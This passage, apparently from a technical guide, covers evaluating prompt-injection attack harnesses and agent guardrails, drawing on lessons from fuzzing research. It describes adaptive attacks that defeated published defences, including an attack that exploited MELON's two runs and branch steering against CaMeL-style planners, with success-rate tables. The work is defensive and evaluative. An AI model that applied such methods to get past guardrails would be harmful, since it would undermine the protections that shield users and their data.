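Grouping attacks by strategy is useful for training a guardrail and for choosing which families of attack to hold back for testing, but it is hard to decide what counts as one strategy. Many of the successful attacks that Nasr and colleagues describe present the injected task as something the agent must do before it can finish the user's task. Some look like system notices and others like messages from an event organiser, so a tester could count them as one strategy or several. Even people who agree on the categories can sort attacks differently, as Iyer and colleagues found with their grid.

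Channels are easier to identify, because the developer can read them from the logs. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models on two separate attack surfaces, using the same success check for both, to study whether conclusions about the models' relative security hold on each. But two unrelated weaknesses can share a channel, and one weakness can appear in several, as when a guardrail misses the same fake notice in an email and in a shared document. Grouping by channel therefore merges some weaknesses and splits others, much as grouping crashes by their last few functions does.

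Grouping by fix comes closest to the software definition. In the example, the developer could make the agent ask the user before sending mail to a new address, then replay all 60 attacks. If that stops the 48 mail attacks, they form one group. A similar confirmation for calendar entries would stop the other 12.

Since chance affects each attempt, one failed replay is weak evidence that a fix works. If the fix does nothing, an attack that works 30% of the time will still fail a single replay 70% of the time, but it will fail ten in a row less than 3% of the time (0.7^10). The developer should also try new wordings from each group, especially after retraining a classifier on the recorded attacks.

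The fix should be narrow enough that the agent still completes nearly all its ordinary tasks. Turning off the agent's tools would stop all 60 attacks, so they would count as one weakness, but the agent would be useless. Even with this rule, two developers who choose different fixes can get different counts from the same log, so a count means little unless the report names the fixes used.

Three of the nine bugs in cxxfilt accounted for about 98% of the crashing inputs, while the two rarest accounted for two and ten inputs. If a guardrail had nine weaknesses with a similarly uneven spread, fixing the three most common would stop nearly all the attacks in the log and bring the ASR close to zero, but the other six would remain.

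## Testing the harness itself: known weaknesses, repeated trials and fair baselines

Nobody knows how many weaknesses a real agent has, so the number a harness finds doesn't show how many it missed. Fuzzing researchers had the same problem with bugs. They ran fuzzers on programs whose bugs they already knew, so they could count what each fuzzer missed.

### From easy planted bugs to real ones

LAVA-M, a benchmark from 2016, consists of four small Unix tools with more than 2,000 bugs inserted by a program. Each bug prints an identifying message when a fuzzer triggers it, so researchers can count bugs without sorting crashes.

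The LAVA-M bugs were too much alike, though. Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020), in *Magma*, point out that they are all simple out-of-bounds memory accesses, triggered when part of the input equals a "magic value". A fuzzer that is good at guessing magic values will do well on LAVA-M even if it is poor at everything else. Klees and colleagues cite experiments in which fairly simple techniques found all the bugs. Even so, 26 of the 150 papers that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed used LAVA-M, some recent ones only for comparison with older results.

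Hazimeh and colleagues built the Magma fuzzing benchmark from real bugs. They studied old security reports and fixes for seven widely used programs and put the faulty code back by hand, restoring 118 bugs in the first version. Next to each bug they added a small check that records whether the fuzzer reached the faulty code and whether it triggered the bug. They also counted how many of the triggered bugs the fuzzer detected. Comparing these counts shows whether a fuzzer needs better inputs to trigger the bugs it reaches or a better oracle to detect the bugs it triggers.

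A benchmark of real bugs has its own bias, because it can include only bugs that somebody has found. Gopinath, Görz and Groce (2022), in *Mutation Analysis*, add that developers often run popular fuzzers such as AFL before they release a program. Bugs that AFL finds easily therefore rarely reach the public records that benchmarks draw on, so AFL can look worse than it is. Fuzzer developers may also tune their tools to a popular benchmark without improving them on other programs.

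### Thousands of small mistakes

Gopinath and colleagues recommend mutation analysis, in which a tester makes many copies of a program, each with one tiny change, and counts how many changes a fuzzer detects. In the restaurant program from the discussion of coverage, one such change would turn "more than 20" people into "20 or more". If the developer has already corrected the misspelling on line 3, the altered program gives a group of exactly 20 a discount it shouldn't get. The program doesn't crash, so a fuzzer that checks only for crashes would miss the change even if it tried a group of 20.

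In *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023) tested four fuzzers on seven programs, using 141,278 deliberate changes to the programs' code. To save time, they tested changes together when they were unlikely to affect one another. Each fuzzer still took about four years of processor time.

The best fuzzer, AFL++, ran the altered code for 30.9% of the changes and detected 28.3% of those, or 8.8% of the total. No fuzzer could reach 100%, because some changes don't affect what the program does. But Görz and colleagues examined undetected changes by hand and found that most did alter the program's behaviour, though few would ever have caused a crash. Better inputs would not have helped detect changes that cause no crash, because the oracle would still have missed them.

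The usual argument for testing with small artificial changes (mutations) instead of real bugs is that tests that catch simple mistakes tend to catch complicated ones too. Görz and colleagues cite several studies that support this, and in their check, 71 of 100 recent vulnerabilities corresponded to one of their mutations. People still choose which types of mutation to make, so some human bias remains.

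### Planting weaknesses in a guardrail

Papers on attack harnesses can report many figures without reporting what share of known weaknesses the harness finds. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses six metrics, including how quickly the harness finds new failures, how many of them experts reject and how reliably they recur, but none of the six measures that share.

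A red team could measure that by planting weaknesses, as fuzzing researchers do. The design below is inferred from fuzzing and would need testing on real guardrails.

The developer makes several private copies of the office agent and gives each copy's guardrail one deliberate hole, which may be easy or hard to find. Suppose the harness then runs 20 times on each copy, with these results:

| What the guardrail fails to check | Runs that found the hole | Estimated power (95% interval) | Chance that such a weakness exists after one clean run |
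|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in a calendar invitation | 19 of 20 | 95% (75–100%) | 17% |
| Emails in Welsh | 9 of 20 | 45% (23–68%) | 69% |
| Shared documents in Welsh that appear to correct an earlier version | 0 of 20 | 0% (0–17%) | 80% |

The last column uses Bayes' rule, as before, to update the estimates of a developer who thought each weakness 80% likely before testing the real agent. One clean run is good evidence that the guardrail checks calendar invitations. It is weak evidence about Welsh emails, where uncertainty in the power estimate alone puts the updated probability of a weakness anywhere from 56% to 75%. The run provides no evidence about the Welsh documents.

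The harness might also break a copy through a weakness that the developer didn't plant. To check, the developer can replay each successful attack several times on a copy without the planted weakness. If the attack still works, it didn't need the planted weakness, and the developer has found a real one.

Magma's separate counts of bugs reached, triggered and detected are useful here too. An attack reaches the hole if the guardrail lets it through because of the hole, and triggers it if the agent then does what the attacker wanted. The harness detects the hole only if the judge records the break. If the agent's model refuses everything that gets past the guardrail, the harness will report zero breaks no matter how often its attacks reach the hole.

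LAVA-M shows why the choice of planted weaknesses matters. If a secret word triggered each one, the test would mostly measure how well the harness guesses secret words. A developer could instead follow Magma and restore old weaknesses by undoing past repairs. But if the same harness originally found those weaknesses, finding them again proves little. Descriptions of them may also be in the attacker model's training data. Unpublished weaknesses found by people or an unrelated harness would make a fairer test.

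Mutation analysis would be easiest for a guardrail made of rules. If a guardrail on tool calls has 40 rules, the developer can make 40 copies, each missing a different rule. If the harness exploits the missing rule in 12 copies, it has found 30% of the deletions. Some of the other 28 deletions may have made no difference, because another rule or the model's own training stops the same attacks. For a classifier, the nearest equivalent is to retrain it without one family of attacks in the training data. That takes more work, and the classifier may still block the missing family because it resembles the others.

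Poor results on planted weaknesses are easier to interpret than good ones. If the harness misses a weakness that a tester can exploit by hand, it will probably miss similar real ones. A harness that finds every planted weakness may be effective, or the developer may have made the weaknesses too easy to find. The evidence linking artificial mistakes to real ones also comes from ordinary code, so the link may not hold for classifiers.

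### One run can pick the wrong winner

Each copy needs twenty runs because a single run can mislead, as fuzzing experiments show. On the program nm, Klees and colleagues reported one AFL run that found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run that found about 800. Those two runs alone would favor AFL, but in the seed experiments, AFLFast's median over 30 runs with the empty seed was nearly three times AFL's.

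Even a difference between medians can be due to chance. In 30 runs of 24 hours each on gif2png, an image converter, AFLFast found a median of 51 crashes and AFL found 39, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The length of the runs also matters. With a different set of seeds on nm, AFLFast led AFL by four crashes to none after six hours, but AFL led by 14 to eight after 24 hours. Both differences were statistically significant, so a researcher could have concluded that either fuzzer was better, depending on when the runs stopped. A red team can avoid this problem by reporting the ASR at several query limits.

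Many researchers ignored the advice to repeat runs and test the difference statistically. Schloegel and colleagues found that 63% of the 150 papers used no statistical test. Another 15% used the Mann-Whitney test, the most common one in fuzzing, but with five or fewer runs per fuzzer, which may be too few to detect a difference.

An example from the same paper shows why. One fuzzer scores 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 in three runs, and another scores 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. The second is obviously better, but the Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the scores. If the fuzzers were equally good, any three of the six places in that order could belong to the first fuzzer, which gives

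6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

equally likely arrangements. In two of them, one fuzzer takes all the top places. The probability of a result this extreme is therefore 2/20, or 10%, and no result from three runs each can be more extreme. A researcher who had decided in advance to look for a difference in only one direction would get exactly 5%, which still isn't below the usual threshold.

With four runs each there are 70 arrangements, so the lowest possible p-value is 2.9%, but a single overlap between the two sets of scores raises the p-value to 5.7%. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs and suggest other tests, such as permutation tests, which shuffle the scores between the fuzzers. With three runs each, a permutation test still has only 20 arrangements and a lowest possible p-value of 10%, so changing the test does not remove the need for more runs.

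A red team should count one complete run of the harness as one result, as Kaur does with adaptive campaigns. Comparing many guardrails also makes it more likely that one will look better than another by chance. Five guardrails make ten pairs, and if the ten comparisons were independent, testing each at the 5% level would give a 40% chance of at least one "significant" difference between equally good guardrails.

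### Where the randomness comes from

Fuzzers choose their mutations with a random number generator, and starting it from the same value each time does not guarantee similar runs. In *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, Zhang, Malmain and colleagues did this with programs that AFL++ rated as perfectly consistent and still got widely different runs.

AFL++ runs diverge partly because it favours inputs that run quickly. A slightly warmer processor or busier machine changes the timing a little, which can change the input that AFL++ mutates next, and the runs then drift further apart. In another case, a system call that occasionally failed made AFL++ keep an input in some runs and discard it in others. In 23-hour runs with standard settings, AFL++ tried from 77 million to 1.6 billion inputs on the database program SQLite.

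Such differences can change which fuzzer performs better. Zhang and colleagues identified nine past FuzzBench experiments that used identical versions of 11 fuzzers and 22 programs, each planned with 20 runs per fuzzer. Only one program produced the same ranking in all nine experiments. On curl, Honggfuzz beat AFL++ on 25 May 2021 and lost to it four days later. One fuzzer fell from second place to ninth in a repeat experiment.

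They also estimate how many runs a comparison needs. Let *P* be the improvement in per cent, and CV the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation between runs as a percentage of the average. For a 95% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% level, each fuzzer needs about

*n* = 1.80 / (Φ(*P* / (√2 × CV)) − 0.5)²

runs, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The formula is unreliable when it gives fewer than ten. By this kind of calculation, 20 runs were enough for about 55% of the pairs of fuzzers in the old experiments.

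The formula can also give a rough estimate for attack harnesses. Suppose a harness has an average ASR of 30% and a standard deviation of six percentage points between runs, which gives a CV of 20%. The table shows how many runs each of two harnesses would need.

| Average ASR of the better harness | Improvement (*P*) | Runs needed per harness |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 10% | about 95 |
| 36% | 20% | about 27 |
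| 42% | 40% | about 10 |

An attack harness's results may well vary more between runs than a fuzzer's, because the attacker model, the agent and often the judge all generate text partly at random. A chance success early in a run can also affect every later attack, much as a small difference in timing does for AFL++.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a small pilot experiment, rather than thousands of runs, to find the programs that best distinguish fuzzers. A red team could likewise use a pilot to find goals that harnesses achieve only some of the time, since a goal that every harness always achieves, or that none ever achieves, can't distinguish them. It should then report how it chose the goals, because the ASR on the selected goals doesn't represent the ASR on the original list.

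### Unequal budgets

More runs can't fix an unfair comparison. Schloegel and colleagues found eight papers that gave fuzzers unequal computing resources. In one, the new fuzzer had twice as many processor cores as the fuzzers it was compared with. In four, the new fuzzer had extra time to analyse the program or prepare seeds before the timed run began.

The measuring tool can also favour one side. The developers' own evaluation of the fuzzer FishFuzz measured every fuzzer's coverage on a version of the program that contained FishFuzz's monitoring code, which counted code that only FishFuzz had been trying to reach. On one program, FishFuzz's average coverage lead over AFL++ was 8.44% by that measure and 1.69% on a standard version.

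Standard tools also have faults. *The Things That Count*, by Holl, Weiß and Borgolte, describes a FuzzBench experiment whose coverage report showed that one branch of SQLite had run about 18 quintillion times. Two parts of the program had updated a counter at once and lost a count, so a later subtraction gave −1, which the software treated as an enormous positive number. Holl and colleagues have planned experiments to test whether such errors are large enough to change fuzzer rankings.

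Red-teaming studies have also made unequal comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues examine one between two attacks on Llama 2 13B, a chat model that Meta released in 2023. One attack, GCG, took 500 steps to compute a string to add to each harmful prompt, and the researchers then judged a single reply. The other left the prompt unchanged and varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. It collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge.

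The researchers who compared the two attacks concluded that varying the settings was more effective than GCG, with reported attack success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. But they gave that attack 392 chances per prompt and GCG only one, so the two figures can't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 chances, using strings from 392 of its 500 steps.

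### Asking the same thing fifty times

If an attack makes many attempts, some of its success may come from repetition alone. Chouldechova and colleagues measured this on Llama 2 7B with the 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 jailbreak methods. They sent each prompt unchanged 50 times, at a high temperature, and counted it as a success if any reply was harmful. The attack success rate was 0.83, while the best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 with about the same number of attempts, and most had scored below 0.6.

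The 0.83 is a poor estimate of how often the model did something harmful, because many of the 160 prompts broke no rule and the judge had 50 chances per prompt to raise a false alarm. The comparison with the 17 methods is more useful, because they used the same prompts and had similar chances for error, although the judge wasn't identical. It suggests that several elaborate methods did no better than asking repeatedly. Llama 2 is far behind current models, so the figures are out of date, but the check is just as easy to run on a new agent.

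A close parallel from fuzzing is DARWIN, a prize-winning fuzzer that uses an evolutionary algorithm to decide which kinds of mutation to try. Schloegel and colleagues built a version that chose at random but was otherwise identical. They found no statistically significant difference in coverage between the two, so they could not show that the evolutionary algorithm helped.

The matching experiment for an attack harness keeps the attacker model and the number of queries but removes the feedback, so the attacker makes independent attempts. Plain resampling measures how much the agent's own randomness contributes, and the version without feedback measures how much the attacker model adds before it learns from earlier attempts. If the complete harness does no better than the version without feedback, its search contributes nothing on this target. Chouldechova and colleagues also suggest Best-of-N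 as a tougher baseline than resampling.

### What a comparison has to report

Suppose a developer is choosing between two guardrails for the office agent and runs the same harness on the agent with each guardrail and with none.

| | No guardrail | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per goal | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Cost per run, including preparation | $120 | $120 | $120 |
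| Complete runs of the harness | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Median ASR (lowest to highest run) | 62% (55–70%) | 21% (15–28%) | 9% (6–13%) |
| ASR from resampling alone | 14% | 11% | 4% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 88% | 86% | 51% |

The budget should include training as well as attempts. A harness that trains its attacker for a day before the first recorded attempt has an advantage like that of the fuzzers with extra preparation time, so the report should include the amount of training. If the method involves training an attacker on each guardrail, both attackers should be trained for equally long. Two harnesses compared on one agent should also have equal budgets, and the comparison should use the latest version of each. The FuzzJIT paper reported 16% to 33% more coverage than an older fuzzer, but when Schloegel and colleagues tried to reproduce the results, they measured 2% to 12% less. They suspect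 that the original comparison used an outdated version of the older fuzzer.

In the control column, which has no guardrail, the agent fails on 62% of the goals, so both guardrails clearly help against this harness. The resampling row shows that repetition alone accounts for only a small part of that 62%, but a larger share of what still gets past guardrail A.

A developer can also check the harness and judge with a dummy agent that refuses every request. Any attack scored as a success against it must be an error. This check is easy to run, but it doesn't test how the judge handles longer or stranger replies. It also helps to log every attempt, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that mismatched comparisons often can't be corrected afterwards without detailed logs.

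Guardrail B has a much lower ASR than A, but the agent completes only 51% of its ordinary tasks with B, compared with 86% with A, so much of B's advantage may come from blocking too much. The ordinary tasks should include some that resemble attacks, such as a colleague's email asking for a meeting that the user wants in the calendar. Without such tasks, a guardrail that blocked every calendar entry requested by email could stop all the duck reminders and appear to cause no false alarms.

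## Attackers that adapt to the defence

Running the same harness against two guardrails makes the comparison fair, but an attacker can study one guardrail and change the method to suit it. Security researchers call this an adaptive attacker, and they usually judge a defence by whether it holds against one.

The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Designs are hard to keep secret because firms sell products, researchers publish papers and employees change jobs. Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. They don't think a defence should count as secure if a rented cluster of processors can break it in a day.

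### The lesson from image classifiers

Research on image classifiers showed that a defence can stop the standard attack and still fail against attacks adapted to it. An adversarial example is an input, such as a slightly altered photograph, that makes a classifier give the wrong label. The standard way to make one is to follow gradients, as some attacks on language models do. Some defences made the gradients useless, so the standard attack failed, but images that fooled the classifier still existed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) introduced three ways to attack such defences and broke seven of the nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

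Adaptive testing then became normal, but it was often done badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more published defences, even though their developers had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and that someone has to tune them to each defence.

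Adaptive attacks are harder to automate against language models than against image models. On images, an algorithm using little compute could beat a defence more reliably than any person, but gradient methods work poorly on text. According to Nasr and colleagues, many developers of language-model defences therefore used fixed lists of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose search with little compute and without adapting it to the defence.

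### Twelve defences tested again

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues retested twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Spotlighting, RPO and Prompt Sandwiching change the model's prompt; Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model to resist attacks. PromptGuard, PIGuard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor are separate guardrails that classify text. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

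For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack that seemed most likely to work. For agents, they mainly used the evolutionary search, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the attacker model and up to 800 queries per scenario. When the defence was a classifier, the attacker model received the classifier's verdict and confidence as well as the usual score from the critic.

The researchers used reinforcement learning against most of the other defences. The attacker model was an unnamed closed model without safety training, and it was given the section of the defence's paper that explained the method. It had 32 sessions per example, and in each session it made five attempts, revising its text after each one. The researchers wrote a separate scoring function for each defence, so people still did part of the adapting.

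Attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against ten of the twelve defences, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Against Data Sentinel, which the researchers measured differently, attacks made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about what the researchers would expect with no defence.

The table compares AgentDojo's standard template, a static attack, with the search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

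| Defence | Agent's model | Static ASR | Search ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI's detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| None | Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B, retrained | 5% | 96% |

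MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% for static attacks, close to the 5% in the retest. Their measurement was sound, but it did not cover attacks that adapt to the defence.

The static column is also a poor predictor of how the guardrails rank against the search. Model Armor did much worse than Protect AI's detector on the template, at 28% against 15%, but the search broke both 90% of the time.

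### When the agent already resists the test

The static template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it could not show whether any guardrail on that agent did anything. The search could tell the defences apart:

| Defence on GPT-5 Mini | Static ASR | Search ASR | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 75% |
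| PromptGuard | 0% | 75% | 77% |
| Protect AI's detector | 0% | 81% | 42% |
| Model Armor | 0% | 56% | 61% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| MELON | 0% | 71% | 66% |

PromptGuard made no difference. The 81% for Protect AI's detector excludes attack goals that became impossible when the detector removed the information the attacker wanted, so it doesn't mean the detector made the agent less safe.

Nasr and colleagues write that prompt-based defences offered no improvement over the undefended model. Spotlighting, which is one such defence, did little for Gemini 2.5 Pro, lowering the search's success rate only from 100% to 99%. Surprisingly, it lowered the rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, about as much as PIGuard did, and the agent completed as many ordinary tasks as before. Some of that drop may be luck, because there was only one search per scenario, but the test is worth repeating because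 Spotlighting requires almost no extra resources.

### What guardrails cost in useful work

PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 72% to 54% on GPT-5 Mini. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it cut the share from 74% to 39%, a 47% loss of useful work, and stopped 29% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Few firms would accept that trade-off, although the comparison is rough because an attacker had up to 800 tries and a user had one.

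False alarms are a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots because a single task can involve many checks, and one blocked document may be enough to ruin the task. Suppose a guardrail wrongly flags 3% of harmless documents and web pages. If an agent has to read 20 of them and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%.

A developer could make the guardrail less sensitive, but it would then let more attacks through. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep their modest resistance if their developers tuned them to a false alarm rate that users could tolerate.

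A guardrail can wrongly block far fewer legitimate messages when the agent has a narrow job. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber uses on its customer-facing agents. It checks each request and reply against a list of what the agent is for, so a ride-booking assistant can turn down a medical question without anyone having to decide whether the question is an attack. In use, it wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages. On the paper's own benchmark the figure was 3.6%, ranging from 0.8% for a travel agent to 6.4% for a banking agent. Such a list would be harder to write for an office agent that is supposed to help with almost anything.

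### Knowledge, feedback and budget

Most adaptive tests give the attacker several advantages at once. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, is unusually explicit about them. Its test attacker has knowledge (a description of the defence), feedback (a summary of what the defence did on each attempt, such as which tool calls it blocked) and a budget of 200 runs per case. If such an attacker succeeds, the ASR doesn't show which of the three it needed, which would be useful information for a developer who wants to make attacks harder.

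**Knowledge of the defence.** The clearest evidence that knowing the defence helps an attacker comes from tests of MELON, which runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise whatever the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call was probably prompted by the tool output rather than the user's request, so MELON raises an alarm. Nasr and colleagues first ran their search against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B without giving the attacker model any information about the defence. The search succeeded in 76% of scenarios because it happened to find attacks that took effect only in the first run. When given a full description of MELON, the attacker model soon began writing attacks designed to do this, and the success rate rose to 95%.

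A description of the defence helped the attacker, but the attacker achieved most of its success without one. Feedback from hundreds of attempts can partly replace such a description.

Pal and colleagues gave their attacker models three levels of information about the guardrail. The first was its general design, the second added which model it ran on and how its prompt was structured, and the third added the exact list of permitted requests. Adding the model and prompt structure did not help the attackers. The list helped most, but the guardrail still blocked over 85% of the attacks from the most capable attacker, compared with more than 90% without it. Commercial attacker models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks, so an attacker without safety training might do better.

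Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model and the user's task. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested the effect of both kinds of knowledge on agents with no added guardrail. Surprisingly, full access to a small open model's internals did not help. The gradient method GCG did no better than a version that proposed changes at random, and tree search, which uses only the agent's replies, succeeded nearly twice as often as GCG (45% against 24%).

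Knowing the user's exact task mattered mainly to the weaker attacker model. The table gives the success rate of tree search against Qwen3-4B.

| Attacker model | Knows the exact task | Must write one attack for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 | 44.6% | 45.2% |

As an attacker, GPT-5 did just as well without knowing what the user would ask as it did when it knew. A developer who tests with a weak attacker model might miss this and conclude that strangers can't do much without that knowledge. Against a GPT-5 agent, though, the GPT-5 attacker's general-purpose attacks failed completely in a type of workplace that it hadn't practised on.

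**Feedback.** Nasr and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no signal would have reduced their search to guesswork, but they did not test this by running the search without scores. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* comes closer to measuring the effect of feedback, with an experiment in which Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked Gemini models with or without seeing the target's reasoning. With 150 queries, seeing the reasoning raised its ASR from 27% to 39% against a copy of itself and from 0% to 8% against Gemini 4 Argon. Against two older models, the gain was only two points. With 100 scenarios per test, any one of these differences could be partly chance, but ASR was higher with the reasoning visible against all four models.

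The harness's shared list of successful strategies made a bigger difference. Argon succeeded in 65% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash when the list stayed empty, and in 95% when it could add to the list as it went along. A test that wipes the attacker's memory after every scenario may therefore greatly underestimate how often an attacker would succeed if they spent a week working through one firm's agents.

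**Budget** is the easiest of the three to isolate, because a tester can measure its effect in a single run. When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of scenarios broken rose from 66% after 150 queries to 90% by the limit of 320, while the attacker's knowledge and feedback stayed the same. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

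More queries help only while the search is still improving, and the search against the twelve defences mostly levelled off well before its limit. An attacker without the idea of treating MELON's two runs differently can find it only by chance, however many queries it has.

### Would a real attacker have all this?

Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that their test favours the attacker. Someone attacking a live agent rarely knows how the firm has set it up, and risks being caught with every failed attempt. They therefore don't offer their figures as estimates of the risk in actual use. Pal and colleagues similarly note that an outsider is unlikely to get the exact list of permitted requests.

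How much this helps depends on whether the attacker can practise somewhere else. If a company sells the office agent to thousands of firms, an attacker can buy a subscription, email their own account and watch what the agent does, without anyone at the target firm seeing the failed attempts. If a firm built the agent for its own staff, the attacker has to guess from outside, and practising on a different model may not help. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks tuned on a small open model almost never worked on GPT-5. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, so they always see the replies.

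A developer can measure some of this by running the harness several times and varying what the attacker is told. For example, one run could tell it only that an email was sent, and another could give it full logs and a description of the guardrail. The first result is closer to what a stranger could do today, and the second is closer to what the stranger could do after practising on a copy.

Partial protection is also useful. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors stop some unskilled attackers, though they wouldn't rely on detectors alone. Defences can also slow down attacks that eventually succeed. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. If each query has an independent 5% chance of alerting the firm, an attacker has a 51% chance of going unnoticed for 13 queries (0.95^13) and a 9% chance for 46. This extra protection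 depends on somebody reading the alerts, and it disappears if the attacker practises on a private copy or reuses a published attack.

### New defences tested adaptively in 2026

Some developers now test their own defences against adaptive attacks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, train an agent to check before each tool call whether the call follows from the user's request. They argue that an attacker can reword an injection endlessly but can't change what the user asked for.

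Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against the RETA defence, with averages of 2.9% and 3.8% on two small models. Each attack was tested on 40 cases per model, so the averages correspond to about seven and nine successes in 240 attempts. That is a good result for models of this size, but the record of earlier defences suggests waiting until other researchers have tried to break RETA before relying on it.

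The same researchers also retested seven older defences. On Qwen3-4B, the defences' highest ASRs averaged 21.7% under static attacks and 41.8% under adaptive ones. Part of the increase may come from the choice of cases, because they measured the static figure on 420 cases and the adaptive figure on 40 that they picked for being vulnerable.

The work on RETA also shows that training on adaptive attacks can make a defender more vulnerable to other attacks. When the training attacks came from a reinforcement-learning attacker that kept reusing two templates, the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. RETA therefore gives its training attacker extra reward for strategies that its earlier attacks don't cover.

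*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups for keeping a secret against an attacker model that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary code that checks each reply before the user sees it, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter suits this task because the developer knows exactly which secrets to look for, but there is no similar list of every harmful thing an office agent could do with a calendar.

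### Defences that limit what the agent can do

Nasr and colleagues left one group of defences out of their retest because the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the scenarios. These defences restrict the agent so that following an injection does little harm, rather than trying to recognise the injection. The principle behind them, stated in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way of triggering an action with serious consequences.

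The best-known example is CaMeL, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes in detail. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts whatever the plan needs, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the plan and labels each value with its source. Before every tool call, it checks those labels against a written policy.

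Suppose the office worker asks for a summary of this morning's mail. The plan is to fetch the mail, summarise it and show the result. Only the second model reads the stranger's line about feeding the ducks. The plan has no calendar step, so no wording of that line can add a reminder, though it could still make the summary wrong.

This protection comes from how the program works, so it doesn't depend on how capable the attacker model is, unlike that of a detector that happens to block every attack in a test. It does depend on the software having no bugs and the labels being correct. Narisetty and colleagues point out that these systems usually trust whatever the user types, so a user who pastes in a stranger's text gives that text the user's authority.

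On AgentDojo, CaMeL let no injection through under its own assumptions, and the agent completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% without CaMeL. The agent also used nearly three times as much text with CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of useful work comparatively modest, while Nasr and colleagues say that such designs noticeably reduce useful work because they suit only some tasks. Both can be true, because most AgentDojo tasks allow an agent to plan before it reads anything, but a request such as "deal with whatever came in this morning" doesn't.

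Other designs keep an ordinary agent and restrict its tool calls with rules. Progent, for example, checks every tool call against a list of what the current task permits. Narisetty and colleagues tested it on an agent running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. AgentDojo's usual attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defence and 4.2% with Progent, and an attack written by hand to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. That attack drew on knowledge of the defence but used no feedback or search. The researchers call their result one small data point, and they warn that developers have tested this class of defences mostly on static attacks, as they did with the defences that later failed.

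An attacker who adapts to a plan-first design would probably stop writing instructions and plant false information instead. Suppose the user says, "If the caterer has confirmed, pay the deposit; otherwise cancel the booking." The plan has to contain both actions, and a stranger who fakes a message from the caterer can choose which one the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. It is a bigger problem for agents that operate a computer screen, whose plans need about ten times as many tool calls and branches as those for AgentDojo.

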